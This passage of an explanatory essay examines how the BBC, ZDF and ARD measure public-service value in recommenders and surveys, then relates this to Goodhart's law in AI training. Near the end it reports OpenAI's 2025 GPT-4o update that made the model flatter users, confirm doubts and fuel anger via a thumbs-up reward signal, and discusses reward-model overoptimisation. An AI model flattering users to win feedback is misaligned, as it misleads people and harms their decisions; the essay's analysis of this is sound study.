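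The test with people was more encouraging. Seven regular radio listeners aged 24 to 32 each spent an hour in a lab, including 20 minutes alone with the player, which played five-minute clips so that everyone heard several programmes. The listeners and seven BBC colleagues from outside the project then each judged 20 recommended programmes. The colleagues also judged the 20 most popular programmes, without knowing which were which. People were interested in, or had already heard, 68% of the recommended programmes and 39% of the popular ones.

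The team reports this difference as highly significant, but the calculation appears to treat every judgement as independent, though they came from only 14 people, half of them BBC staff. The comparison was also with the most popular programmes, not the standard model, which had been more accurate on past data. Nobody knows whether listeners would have accepted lower accuracy for the extra variety.

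Participants liked the range of programmes but were frustrated when similar ones appeared next to each other. Surprisal doesn't measure this repetition because it scores each programme separately, so ten obscure programmes on the same subject would score highly.

### What old schedules would teach

Cowlishaw and colleagues planned to fix the ordering by learning from the BBC's past broadcast schedules. Schedules are an attractive source because they record thousands of decisions by people who knew how to follow a grim documentary with something lighter, and nobody has to put that skill into a formula.

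However, schedulers also had to fill fixed slots on one channel for everyone, with an audience that changed with the time of day. A personal stream doesn't have these constraints. Suppose schedulers always put religious programmes early on Sunday morning, partly because few people were listening then. A model trained on the schedules would learn that religion doesn't follow comedy in the evening, and would avoid that sequence even for a listener who might have enjoyed it. The schedule records the decision without the reason, so the model can't separate good judgement from a shortage of airtime.

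When past schedules are the target, any departure from them also counts as an error. If today's editors decide that the old schedules neglected Welsh science, a stream that corrects this will match them less closely and score worse. The labels cause a milder form of the same problem, because the model can easily find programmes on subjects that editors tagged carefully but may miss others. Having editors review a system's output today avoids part of this problem, because they can change their minds.

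### How a recommender wins approval

The BBC later included measures of novelty and diversity in its optimisation, McGovern, Nicolson and Videnova report in *Machine learning and editorial collaboration within the BBC*. They worked at Datalab, the team that built the BBC's recommenders. For impartiality, they mention measures of statistical fairness, which show whether a model's results are skewed. These don't capture what editors mean by impartiality, because a model can treat every group of listeners alike and still recommend five programmes in a row that support the same policy.

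The recommendation team later concluded that the usual offline and live metrics don't capture the BBC's remit. It needed recommendations that were engaging and impartial, reflected the diversity of the audience and had enough breadth and depth to help people understand the world. There were no established metrics for this, so the team made editors' acceptance the benchmark.

The work starts with a meeting of data scientists, editors and product managers, who are responsible for what a service should achieve. The data scientists narrow down the candidate models by comparing their accuracy (measured by NDCG, for example) and coverage on past data. If one model is more accurate and another covers more of the catalogue, the data scientists choose between them with the editors and product managers of the service that will use the model, such as iPlayer, the BBC's video platform.

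Editors may then audit the content to check how much there is, how well staff have labelled it and which niche or priority topics it covers. They also list items that should be hard to recommend well, such as programmes on political, legal or distressing subjects. The team feeds sample content into a prototype, and editors use an internal web tool to rate individual recommendations on a qualitative scale and comment in free text. The data scientists adjust the model or add rules, and the editors rate again, until the scores reach a threshold. The BBC's Ivan Alvarez calls this a "subjective evaluation framework" in *Building editorial values into scalable algorithmic recommendation systems*, a talk that starts from the idea that recommendations are editorial choices.

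Editors can find problems with far fewer checks if they review difficult test items. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is unacceptable. Editors who check 200 random recommendations have an 82% chance of finding no problem at all. If the unacceptable recommendations all involve sensitive programmes, and one in five recommendations of such programmes is unacceptable, editors who check only 20 of these have a 99% chance of finding at least one. However, scores from a difficult sample don't measure how good the recommendations usually are.

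Many of the problems editors find lead to business rules. Some rules block items, and others lower or raise their scores. The BBC's editorial lead for recommenders told Iordache and colleagues that programmes about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders should stay available but be recommended only when very relevant. Automatic tests in the code check that the rules still work after each change.

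The team also corrected one personalised recommender for popularity bias with inverse propensity scoring, which divides each click by the probability that the system displayed the item. Suppose a service with 10,000 users shows a crime series to 5,000 of them, and 250 click. It shows a council debate to 100, and 8 click. The crime series has more raw clicks, but its corrected score is 250 / 0.5 = 500, while the debate's is 8 / 0.01 = 800. The correction is noisy for rarely shown items, since four fewer clicks would cut the debate's score to 400. It also can't help a programme that the system has never shown.

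Finally, editors and product managers monitor the recommendations the system would give on the live service. The team releases it only if it stays above a quality threshold for a set number of weeks in a row. This guards against luck and quiet news weeks. If a weak recommender has a 50% chance of passing in any one week, it has a 6% chance of passing four weeks in a row. But a good recommender that passes 90% of weeks would still fail to pass four in a row about a third of the time, so a stricter rule also delays good systems.

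### What editors notice and what approval costs

The BBC makes or commissions everything it recommends, and editors have checked each item before publication. When they review a recommender, they therefore mostly judge how it combines items and the contexts in which it shows them, where ordinary metrics are weakest. Suppose the system recommends an old documentary about a defendant below a news report on their ongoing murder trial. The documentary is highly relevant, probably little-watched and perhaps very clickable, so it would do well on accuracy and novelty, but an editor would recognise that it could prejudice the jury. Editors can also object to problems that nobody thought of when the project started, which the metrics therefore don't cover.

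A rating of 2 out of 5 shows a data scientist that something is wrong, but a comment such as "this charity appeal closed in March" also shows her what to fix. Datalab had previously handled legal risk with a checklist that its data scientists didn't really understand. Talking to legal advisers let them write narrower rules.

Approval takes a lot of skilled time, however. The BBC publishes thousands of items a day, so editors can review only a tiny sample, and the lead data scientist told Iordache and colleagues that some product staff felt editorial intervention slowed them down. According to the same interviews, product teams were willing to launch before editors felt comfortable. Requiring editors' approval lets them hold out, but they will feel pressure to give it sooner when a launch date is close.

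Another weakness is that experienced editors often disagree, as they did in the EBU's test. A recommender could pass a threshold of 4 with a panel that rates it 4.1 on average but fail with one that rates it 3.8. The BBC could estimate this effect by having two panels rate the same recommendations independently. Most of the editors who take part are digital specialists used to working with technical teams, so they may judge recommendations differently from a religious affairs producer or a local radio editor.

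Editors' approval is also subject to Goodhart's law, though less obviously than a formula is. The data scientists adjust the system until the editors' scores are high enough. If the editors keep seeing the same difficult items, the data scientists can raise the scores by writing a rule for each one, without improving anything else. Engineers avoid this in offline tests by holding back some data until the end, and editors could likewise save a second list of difficult items for the final round.

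Editors who approve a list also can't know how it will affect someone over a year. They don't usually judge a whole page either, because they use the tool to rate individual recommendations. The recommendation team sensibly aims for diversity across all the rows of a page rather than within each row, but checking for that diversity requires someone to rate the whole page.

### Values before launch, clicks afterwards

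The team measured the success of live recommenders by click-through rate. It called this approach naïve and said it was working on better measures, but expected this to take a long time. Clicks capture only a single session, and optimising for them can mean showing people what they already know they want. The team considered measuring whether people come back, but thought this would still be a limited measure. It also had no good solution for universality.

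The BBC uses public service values to decide whether a recommender may launch, and engagement to choose the best of the approved versions. For example, if the threshold were an average editors' score of 4.0 and three versions passed, the BBC would choose the one with the highest engagement.

| Version | Editors' score | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | 4.4% |
| B | 4.3 | 4.7% |
| C | 4.1 | 5.0% |

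A team that judges live performance by clicks will keep C, the version that editors liked least, and A gets no credit for far exceeding the threshold. If the next round of candidates starts from C, the system may stay close to the minimum for years, even though every version passes the review. This doesn't happen where editors and audiences like the same things, which may be quite often. The threshold matters most where their preferences differ, but there it only sets a minimum.

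*Behind the Screen* (Benest, Birchall and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Leeds and a charity that promotes international programming, tested iPlayer in early 2025 and found a pattern that this arrangement could easily produce. The researchers created accounts with different viewing habits. One watched only programmes that the homepage promoted, two a week for three months, while three others watched only arts, international or religious programmes. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage every day for six weeks and compared it with the homepage for a visitor who hadn't signed in.

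That visitor saw 20 programmes from these three genres among the 100 most prominent. Personalisation raised that number for the accounts that had watched one of the genres, but lowered it to 9 for the account that had followed the homepage's own suggestions. That account saw none in its top ten, where the visitor and the other accounts saw three to five.

Editors had largely chosen the homepage that a new visitor sees, so the account lost half of these programmes by watching what the editors promoted. An editor rating the recommendations one at a time would not have noticed the loss, because each programme on the page was presumably acceptable. The evidence comes from a single account that had watched about 26 programmes, and watching different promoted programmes might have changed the result. Benest and colleagues also couldn't see the algorithm, so they can't say what caused the drop.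 Even so, the 9 programmes were more than any of the three commercial broadcasters in the study showed a new visitor. ITVX showed none, Channel 5 four and Channel 4 five.

### New pressure on the method in 2025 and 2026

The BBC's stated ambitions go beyond requiring recommenders to meet a threshold before launch. In its 2024 strategy, the BBC promised algorithms built around impartiality, breadth and depth, according to Iordache and colleagues. The BBC Annual Plan for 2025/26, however, presents better personalisation as a way to help people find content they love and to increase digital reach. *The personalisation dilemma in public service media*, published in October 2025 by the Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures, still listed metrics for public service values as a gap in research and called the results of "public service algorithms" elusive. The centre is independent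 but hosted by the BBC, so it should know if the BBC had solved the problem.

A reorganisation has made approval harder to define. The BBC used to have separate personalisation teams for iPlayer, Sounds and news, but by 2024 it was moving to shared components that several services can use. A component that editors have approved for drama may behave differently with news, so they would need to approve each use. Generated content makes approval harder still. The Responsible Innovation Centre reports that the BBC is developing an AI learning companion for Bitesize, its study service for schools. Editors can check a sample of recommendations from a known catalogue, but a companion that writes new answers has no catalogue to audit. The centre lists editorial safeguards that work at this scale as another research gap.

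*Editorial control of news curation for personalisation*, from BBC News Labs, describes a prototype, inspired by Swedish Radio's tool, in which editors write the personalisation rules and preview what different readers would get. Their judgement would therefore keep shaping the ranking after launch. The audience has less of a say. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 study made nine recommendations, listed by the University of Exeter, including expanding public participation in design and evaluation. Licence fee payers on the review panel might object to different things than editors do, such as a page that keeps offering them the same four series.

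Unlike VRT, the BBC has no legal duty to broaden tastes, and outside pressure on its ranking seems unlikely to increase. The BBC has asked for a lighter framework that puts more weight on growth in the current review of its Charter (VideoWeek, 2026). Benest and colleagues want a stricter one, including an annual public statement of the principles behind each broadcaster's algorithms and access to data for outside researchers.

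The newest plan concerns impartiality. In May 2026 Matt Brittin, on his second day as director general, told staff that the BBC was exploring a "sat nav around bias". Broadcast's *New DG tells staff he will build a ‘sat nav around bias’* reports that the system would analyse news and other content for patterns, such as how often certain words or types of contributor appear. He gave no details of the technology. Counting across the whole output suits the BBC's guidelines on impartiality but, as at ZDF, doesn't show whether any one person gets a balanced selection. To find out, the BBC would have to run the same counts on the pages people see, as the Leeds researchers did from outside with five homepages.

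## The ZDF-Compass: measuring public value mainly by asking the audience

The BBC judges its live recommenders by click-through rate because it lacks a better measure. ZDF has tried to build one, but for the whole broadcaster rather than a recommender. The ZDF-Compass, announced in 2022, combines viewing figures, surveys and other data on everything ZDF offers, from the evening news to TikTok clips.

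Riemann, a media researcher at the University of Mainz, studied how ZDF developed the ZDF-Compass. He analysed public and internal documents and, between February and April 2024, interviewed six people from ZDF and its youth service funk and one outside expert. The interviewees were managers and advisers, so the study gives little insight into what editors think. ZDF was still working on the system, so Riemann could only estimate its effects on programmes.

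### A duty to report on quality

German broadcasters have long had to state their aims. IRIS Merlin (2006), a European newsletter on media law, reports that ZDF had to submit a statement of objectives every two years. The Television Council, which supervises ZDF, then checked whether it had met those objectives. The Interstate Media Treaty between Germany's federal states later required each broadcaster to report every two years on how it fulfilled its remit and on the quality and quantity of its services.

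An amendment that took effect on 1 July 2023 went further and gave the supervisory bodies the task of setting quality standards and standardised processes for checking them (Rathaus Bremen, 2023). The Television Council therefore needed a way to measure quality.

ZDF's *Bericht gemäß § 31 Abs. 2 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2023), a report to the state parliaments, presents the Compass as that method, along with a "self-commitment" listing ZDF's goals for 2023 and 2024. Experts from three research institutions, including the University of Mainz, help the council use the Compass.

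Riemann concludes that the expected change in the law was the main reason for the Compass, ahead of any wish to counterbalance commercial metrics. Managers also wanted to combine scattered surveys and data. They wanted departments to agree on goals in advance and be evaluated later, rather than pick whichever figure had just improved.

### Four circles

The Compass consists of four concentric circles. Its logic is that people have to use a programme before they can judge its quality, and that use and perceived quality lead to impact.

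| Circle | Example indicators | Main data sources |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Watch time, reach, market share, interactions on social media | Viewing data, social media statistics, outside providers |
| Quality | Trust, diversity, accessibility, relevance to society, reputation in each genre | Surveys, awards, media monitoring, statistics on contributors |
| Impact | Whether ZDF informs, educates, entertains, gives advice and conveys culture | Surveys and ZDF's own audience panel |
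| Acceptance | Whether time with ZDF is well spent, whether it supports social cohesion, whether it is worth its share of the fee | Surveys |

The acceptance circle reflects the original idea of public value. In 1995, the management scholar Mark Moore argued that public managers must show that their results justify what society gives up to get them. Each German household pays a monthly broadcasting fee of €18.36 (KEF, 2026), and ZDF asks people whether its €4.69 share is worth paying.

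The quality circle has the widest mix of data. ZDF counts awards and partnerships with civil society groups, and it planned to use AI software to record the gender and age of people on screen. The experts Riemann interviewed pointed out that such counts don't capture how a programme portrays these people. A drama could cast equal numbers of men and women and still make every woman a victim. The Compass measures trust, programme evaluation and reputation mainly through surveys.

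### From a legal duty to a survey answer

Education is one goal that changes a lot on its way into the Compass. Under the current treaty text, published by Thuringia's media regulator TLM as *Medienstaatsvertrag (MStV)* (2025), the broadcasters' offerings must serve education, along with culture, information and advice, to meet society's democratic, social and cultural needs.

ZDF's self-commitment turns this into several goals, including that ZDF "helps people understand the world better". That goal covers knowledge programmes, news, background reports and investigations, so it no longer separates teaching people from keeping them up to date. A film about how inflation works and a report on this month's inflation rate both contribute to it.

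The impact circle again treats education as a separate indicator. Surveys measure it by how far people agree that ZDF helps them learn, understand connections, empathise with other perspectives and think further about a topic. Riemann illustrates the approach with the statement "ZDF helps me better understand the world", which most closely matches an item his table lists under "inform". The two indicators overlap so much that one answer could be evidence for either.

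This step leaves out how much viewers actually learned. Suppose 80% of viewers say they learned something from a lively documentary on pensions, but the share who can explain how pensions work rises only from 40% to 45%. After a drier documentary, 55% say they learned something, and the share who can explain pensions rises from 40% to 65%. The lively documentary scores higher in the survey, although viewers learned more from the drier one. To detect this, ZDF would have to test viewers before and after, which costs far more than asking them whether they agree with a statement.

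Finally, ZDF combines the answers into one figure for the whole broadcaster, so the figure doesn't show which programmes taught people anything. It can also hide who benefited. If agreement rises from 70% to 75% among four fifths of the population and falls from 50% to 40% among the rest, the average still rises from 66% to 68%, even though the fall should worry a broadcaster with a duty to serve everyone.

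The survey is still useful because only viewers can report some failures, such as a catalogue full of lectures that experts consider educational but viewers find bewildering.

### Can viewers judge what is good for society?

ZDF's managers chose this focus on users deliberately. One adviser to the supervisory boards called it the biggest culture shock of the project. In the past, he said, the attitude at public broadcasters had been more like "if we do this, then it's already quality". Managers thought ZDF had to ask users if people were to accept it, and that doing so would keep it from constantly comparing itself with ARD.

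ZDF still measures itself against its competitors, however. Its targets for 2023 and 2024 included remaining Germany's most watched channel and people's favourite one, and keeping first or second place in 24 of 32 genres in a survey of its reputation. ZDF could meet or miss such a target because a competitor's performance changed, even if its own stayed the same.

Some of the experts doubted that individuals can always judge quality and its effects on society. A viewer knows whether a programme held her attention, but she can't easily tell whether ZDF strengthens social cohesion, because that depends on millions of other people. An investigation into bribery may also benefit people who never watched it and would not mention it in a survey.

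Diversity of opinion is the most difficult value to measure by asking the audience. ZDF's target was for more people to agree that its programmes offer diverse opinions. But each person sees only a small part of the output, and on a personalised page the recommender chooses that part. Someone who is shown mostly views she shares may find ZDF's coverage balanced. The survey result could improve as recommendations become more one-sided.

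ARD relies more on analysing programmes and on journalistic standards, according to Riemann. ARD's broadcasting councils set and monitor quality standards under their guideline, hr-Rundfunkrat's *Qualitätsrichtlinie der Rundfunkräte* (2023), and ARD takes the monitoring results into account in its own report. Analysts can count how many parties a talk show invited or check whether a report names its sources, regardless of what viewers thought, but they can't tell from the programme whether viewers understood it.

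The contrast is one of emphasis. By 2019, MDR, ARD's broadcaster for part of eastern Germany, had run a representative survey for five years, and ARD Media's *Zusammenfassungen* described it that year as MDR's core instrument for measuring success, quality and public value. ZDF's archive department checks about 120 scripts a year, but ZDF's published credibility targets refer to survey answers and certification by the Journalism Trust Initiative, an outside body, and not to the errors these checks find. Adding the error rate would take little extra work and give the council one measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on ZDF's reputation.

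### Viewing figures keep their lead

Managers explicitly rank metrics only within the usage circle, where watch time and reach come before figures such as the number of followers. Watch time and reach can still rank programmes differently. If a million people watch a ten-minute news programme and 300,000 watch a 45-minute drama, the news programme has the greater reach, but the drama has more watch time, at 13.5 million minutes against 10 million.

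Managers did not decide how much weight usage should have relative to quality, impact or acceptance. Riemann thinks this makes the familiar usage figures more likely to keep dominating. In Leibniz-HBI's *Sascha Hölig on His Work on ZDF's Self-Regulation Declaration*, Hölig, who had advised the supervisory Television Council for two years, said the Compass produced so many figures that it was sometimes hard to keep track of what they showed and whether ZDF had reached its goals.

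The problem is more serious for single programmes. ZDF piloted a Format-Compass, in which managers and editors agree on a programme's main purpose, such as informing or entertaining, its target audience and the usage metrics that suit it. The pilot left out the quality circle, partly for simplicity and partly because the data were missing. This put political programmes at a disadvantage, since much of their value to society belongs in that circle, and a programme that performs badly may lose its place.

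One manager said he wanted the agreed goals to give editors "secure guard rails" within which they could try things. But he also expected editors to keep saying that a show had poor numbers and something had to change.

The difficulty of collecting survey data helps to explain why. ZDF routinely gets viewing figures for every programme, but a survey has to reach enough people who saw the programme. If 60% of 1,000 respondents agree with a statement about ZDF, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If only 5% of them watched a particular programme, 50 people can answer questions about it, and the margin grows to about 14 points. An improvement from 60% to 68% would then be too small to detect reliably.

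ZDF's own panel, ZDFmitreden, could reduce this problem. ZDF planned for about 50,000 members. If all of them answered, 2,500 would have seen the programme, and the margin of error would shrink to about 2 points. But a larger panel doesn't correct for who chooses to join. ZDF weights the panel by characteristics such as gender, education and place of residence, but if people who like ZDF are more willing to join in every one of these groups, the weighted result will still be too favourable.

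### New duties since December 2025

The law has changed since Riemann's interviews. A reform of the treaty, in force since 1 December 2025, requires ARD, ZDF and the radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio to develop indicators and procedures that make analyses of their performance comparable. The analyses must pay particular attention to six criteria:

- availability and accessibility
- use by the target groups, in quantity and quality
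- effects on people's opinion-forming and on public debate
- balance and the variety of topics and opinions, including in comparison with the other public broadcasters
- what culture, education, information, advice and entertainment contribute to the remit
- innovation, including in comparison with other providers.

The Compass already has data on most of these. Balance will be the hardest criterion to assess with surveys, because ZDF and ARD have different audiences, and their ratings of how balanced each broadcaster seems can't be compared fairly. Analysts would have to examine both broadcasters' programmes by the same method. The reform also weakens the managers' argument for looking less at ARD. But the treaty does not weight the six criteria, so it leaves open the same question as the Compass does.

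The reform also creates a Media Council of six independent experts, who will report every two years on whether the broadcasters together fulfil their remit. Politik & Kultur's *Die Qualität im Blick* explains that before the reform each broadcaster's own council checked its work, and no body looked at the system as a whole. The broadcasters' supervisory bodies elect four of the members, and the heads of the state governments appoint the other two. If the Media Council finds shortcomings, the broadcasters must discuss them and consider what to do, and the council will assess their response in its next report.

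The treaty's revised section on reporting, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 31 Satzungen, Richtlinien, gemeinsame Maßstäbe und Berichtspflichten*, no longer includes the broadcasters' two-yearly report. The duty to set and check quality standards remains. ARD (2025) still submitted a report under the old rule on 4 December, three days after the reform took effect, with plans for 2025 and 2026 and a review of the previous period.

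### What a recommender could take from the Compass

So far ZDF uses the Compass to evaluate its recommender, not to direct it. The self-commitment lists the recommender under accessibility, in the quality circle, and sets the target of making more of the total catalogue visible. ZDF also planned to develop a measure of how varied people's use is and to ask visitors for their opinion on the site.

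It would be tempting to go further and use the Compass as a ranking objective, since it already contains ZDF's official goals. Suppose ZDF's engineers combine two circles:

score = (1 − w) × usage + w × impact

Suppose a thriller has a usage score of 0.9 and an explainer on pensions has 0.3. The impact survey covers only ZDF as a whole, so both programmes get the same impact score, say 0.7. With an impact weight of w = 0.5, the thriller ranks higher, by 0.80 to 0.50. With w = 0.9, it still ranks higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. Even if the Television Council voted to give impact 90% of the weight, the system would still rank programmes by their usage scores.

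Surveys on single programmes would change this. If the explainer scored 0.9 for impact and the thriller 0.5, the explainer would come first whenever w was above 0.6. ZDF would then have to choose w, which its managers left open. As with Play Suisse's estimated ratings, the explainer's score would come only from people who had chosen to watch it. A system that maximised such scores would favour programmes that make people feel informed, such as the lively documentary on pensions.

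The purposes that the Format-Compass assigns to programmes may be more useful, because they exist for each programme and need no survey. Under the treaty, the full breadth of the remit should be perceptible on the first level of the broadcasters' portals, which includes the start page. ZDF could turn this into a constraint, for example by requiring every start page to show at least one programme for each of the five purposes near the top. The Television Council could check this on the pages that individual people see. The constraint would still depend on accurate labels, since a talk show whose agreed purpose is "inform" would count towards the minimum even when an episode was not informative.

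## The same problem in setting objectives for AI systems

The flaws in the Compass's indicators would matter much more if a recommender used them to rank programmes. People who train AI systems have the same problem, because they want a system to be helpful and honest but can only train it on scores that stand in for those qualities.

While writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart described the effect: statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, imagine someone who can't measure their goal directly, so they keep only the options that score highest on a metric that usually rises with it. But that relationship was observed before anyone selected by the metric, and the selection itself can end it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this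 happens and point out that the effect matters more when more power goes into optimising the metric.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imprecise metric. Suppose each programme's score is its true value plus a random error, and that both vary around 0 with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 1. On average, the top-scoring programme out of 10 then has a score of 2.2 and a true value of 1.1, while the top-scoring programme out of 5,000 has a score of 5.2 and a true value of 2.6. Choosing from more programmes gives a better pick but also widens the gap between score and value. ARD's live test is a real example, because the model with the highest click rate was probably also a little lucky.

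No metric avoids this effect entirely, and it is fairly harmless while large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it becomes harmful when extreme errors are more common than extreme differences in true value. Among the top-scoring items, those with higher scores can then have lower true value. The BBC's correction for popularity bias, which gives more weight to clicks on rarely shown items, could produce such errors. If the system showed a programme to one user in 10,000 and that user clicked by accident, the single click would count as 10,000. Engineers can prevent this by capping the weight.

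Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a measure reaches a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Diversity scores fit this pattern well. Among ordinary lists, more variety often goes with more clicks, but the most varied lists in ARD's test were random ones.

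In causal Goodhart, the person who wants a better score changes whatever produces it. A teacher who changes the grades raises the metric without teaching anyone anything. The most likely case among broadcasters is VRT's taste score, which rises when people spread their viewing over more categories. Varied viewing is good evidence of broad tastes as long as viewers choose for themselves. Once the recommender shows them more categories, their viewing may become more varied just because the page is more varied. It's uncertain whether this happened, since some viewers may have come to like what they were shown. VRT could find out by switching the feature off for some viewers and checking whether their viewing stayed varied.

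Adversarial Goodhart involves other people who respond to the metric in pursuit of their own goals. The usual example is a story, which may not be true, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. Swedish Radio's reporters also adapted to their ratings, but they are only a partial example because they largely shared the broadcaster's aims and managers wanted them to adapt. A recommender is not an example because it has no goal that competes with its metric, so only the people who make, label or rate programmes can game the score.

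### Ranking by something other than clicks

If clicks are a poor proxy, one alternative is to ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The table shows how the engagement-based list differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

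| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 |
| The tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| The author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| The tweet improved the reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| The reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| The reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but people preferred the political tweets they would have seen without the ranking to the ones it chose.

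Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The new lists contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's, but mostly because the ranking dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

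This would be a serious fault for a broadcaster with a duty of balance, and more accurate surveys would not fix it, because people had accurately reported that they preferred their own side. The result may be partly due to the small pool of about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without readers seeing more from their own side.

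Platforms also have far less of this kind of data than they have click data, because they can record a click or its absence each time they display an item, while few people answer surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, mostly from large platforms and universities. The participants thought non-engagement signals had much unrealised potential but named the quantity and quality of the data as barriers.

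A language model can fill this gap by rating every post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts with at least four.

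The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days. A browser extension then changed the treatment groups' feeds for seven days, moving flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and adding more of them in the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

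The preprint found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The differences in the preprint were in the same direction, but too small to rule out chance.

A larger and longer experiment gives a better idea of how such changes affect time spent. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five new ranking methods, which changed their desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. Across all five methods, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. So X's own ranking could still be improved on both the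 warmth gap and time spent, as Castells and Jannach suggest may be true of a working recommender.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers examined ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding on one of them more likely, but the estimates for all five methods pointed towards less polarisation. The method most relevant to public broadcasters added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It reduced polarisation but had no significant effect on how much people knew about the news, so a broadcaster can't assume that filling part of every page with information will inform its audience.

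### Weights, constraints and judges

Clicks, survey answers and hostility scores all differ from the goal, so designers combine them or check them against something else. Designers do this in three main ways, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process for training and releasing ChatGPT that uses all three.

| Remedy | At a public broadcaster | At OpenAI | What only this remedy needs |
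|---|---|---|---|
| Several weighted objectives | RTS scores films on five signals | Training rewards answers on several signals | An exchange rate between the objectives |
| A constraint | ARD removes news older than 48 hours | A model must pass safety tests before launch | A threshold and a reliable test of what meets it |
| Human or model judges | BBC editors rate recommendations | Experts try out each new model | Judgement that stays sound on unfamiliar cases |

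Designers can easily set the exchange rate without noticing. In one of the methods they tested, Stray and colleagues averaged a post's scores for qualities such as compassion and curiosity, then subtracted the average of its scores for insults, outrage and similar features. This gives a point of compassion the same weight as a point of insult. That may be reasonable, but it is a decision about values, as is the choice of λ in a broadcaster's ranking formula.

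With a constraint that every page must include a news item, nobody has to work out how many clicks that item is worth. But a system that otherwise maximises clicks will fill the news slot with the most clickable item that counts as news, perhaps a celebrity's trial. The test of what counts as news therefore has to be stricter the harder the system optimises. The news quota in the experiment depended on experts' ratings of the sources.

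Judges can object to things that no formula or rule covers. People are too slow to judge everything, since participants in that experiment saw 196 million items in six months. Models are fast enough, but their scores become another proxy once a system optimises them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies this problem in reward models, which learn people's preferences from their choices between answers and then score a language model's answers during training. In the paper's example, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

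OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

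An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has 20% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If user feedback has 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Developers can therefore reward flattery without intending to, by adding a useful signal and not checking what it displaces.

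A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, much as a click records which title looked attractive, but neither measures whether the person was better off a month later.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none reported flattery. The company had no test for flattery, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched it and began to withdraw it three days later. The company now says it will block a launch over qualitative doubts even when A/B tests look good, which brings its process closer to the BBC's gate before launch. But the BBC set up its gate because it had no metric for its values, while OpenAI had metrics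 and trusted them over its experts. An editor's veto may become harder to defend as metrics improve.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A broadcaster's recommender is unusually safe when it makes mistakes, because editors have already checked every programme in the catalogue. At worst, it combines acceptable items badly or shows them to the wrong person. A chatbot writes new text each time, and some AI systems also run code and act on other computers.

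The recommender is also a weak optimiser. If it scores 5,000 programmes, it can exploit only its metric's errors on those 5,000. A language model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can write 10^80 different sequences of 20 words, and training it to maximise a score pushes it towards those that the scorer overrates. A weak optimiser can still do harm, because a recommender changes what people watch and therefore the data it learns from. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that the harmful form of the law may apply to almost any algorithm that changes a complex environment, even one without machine learning.

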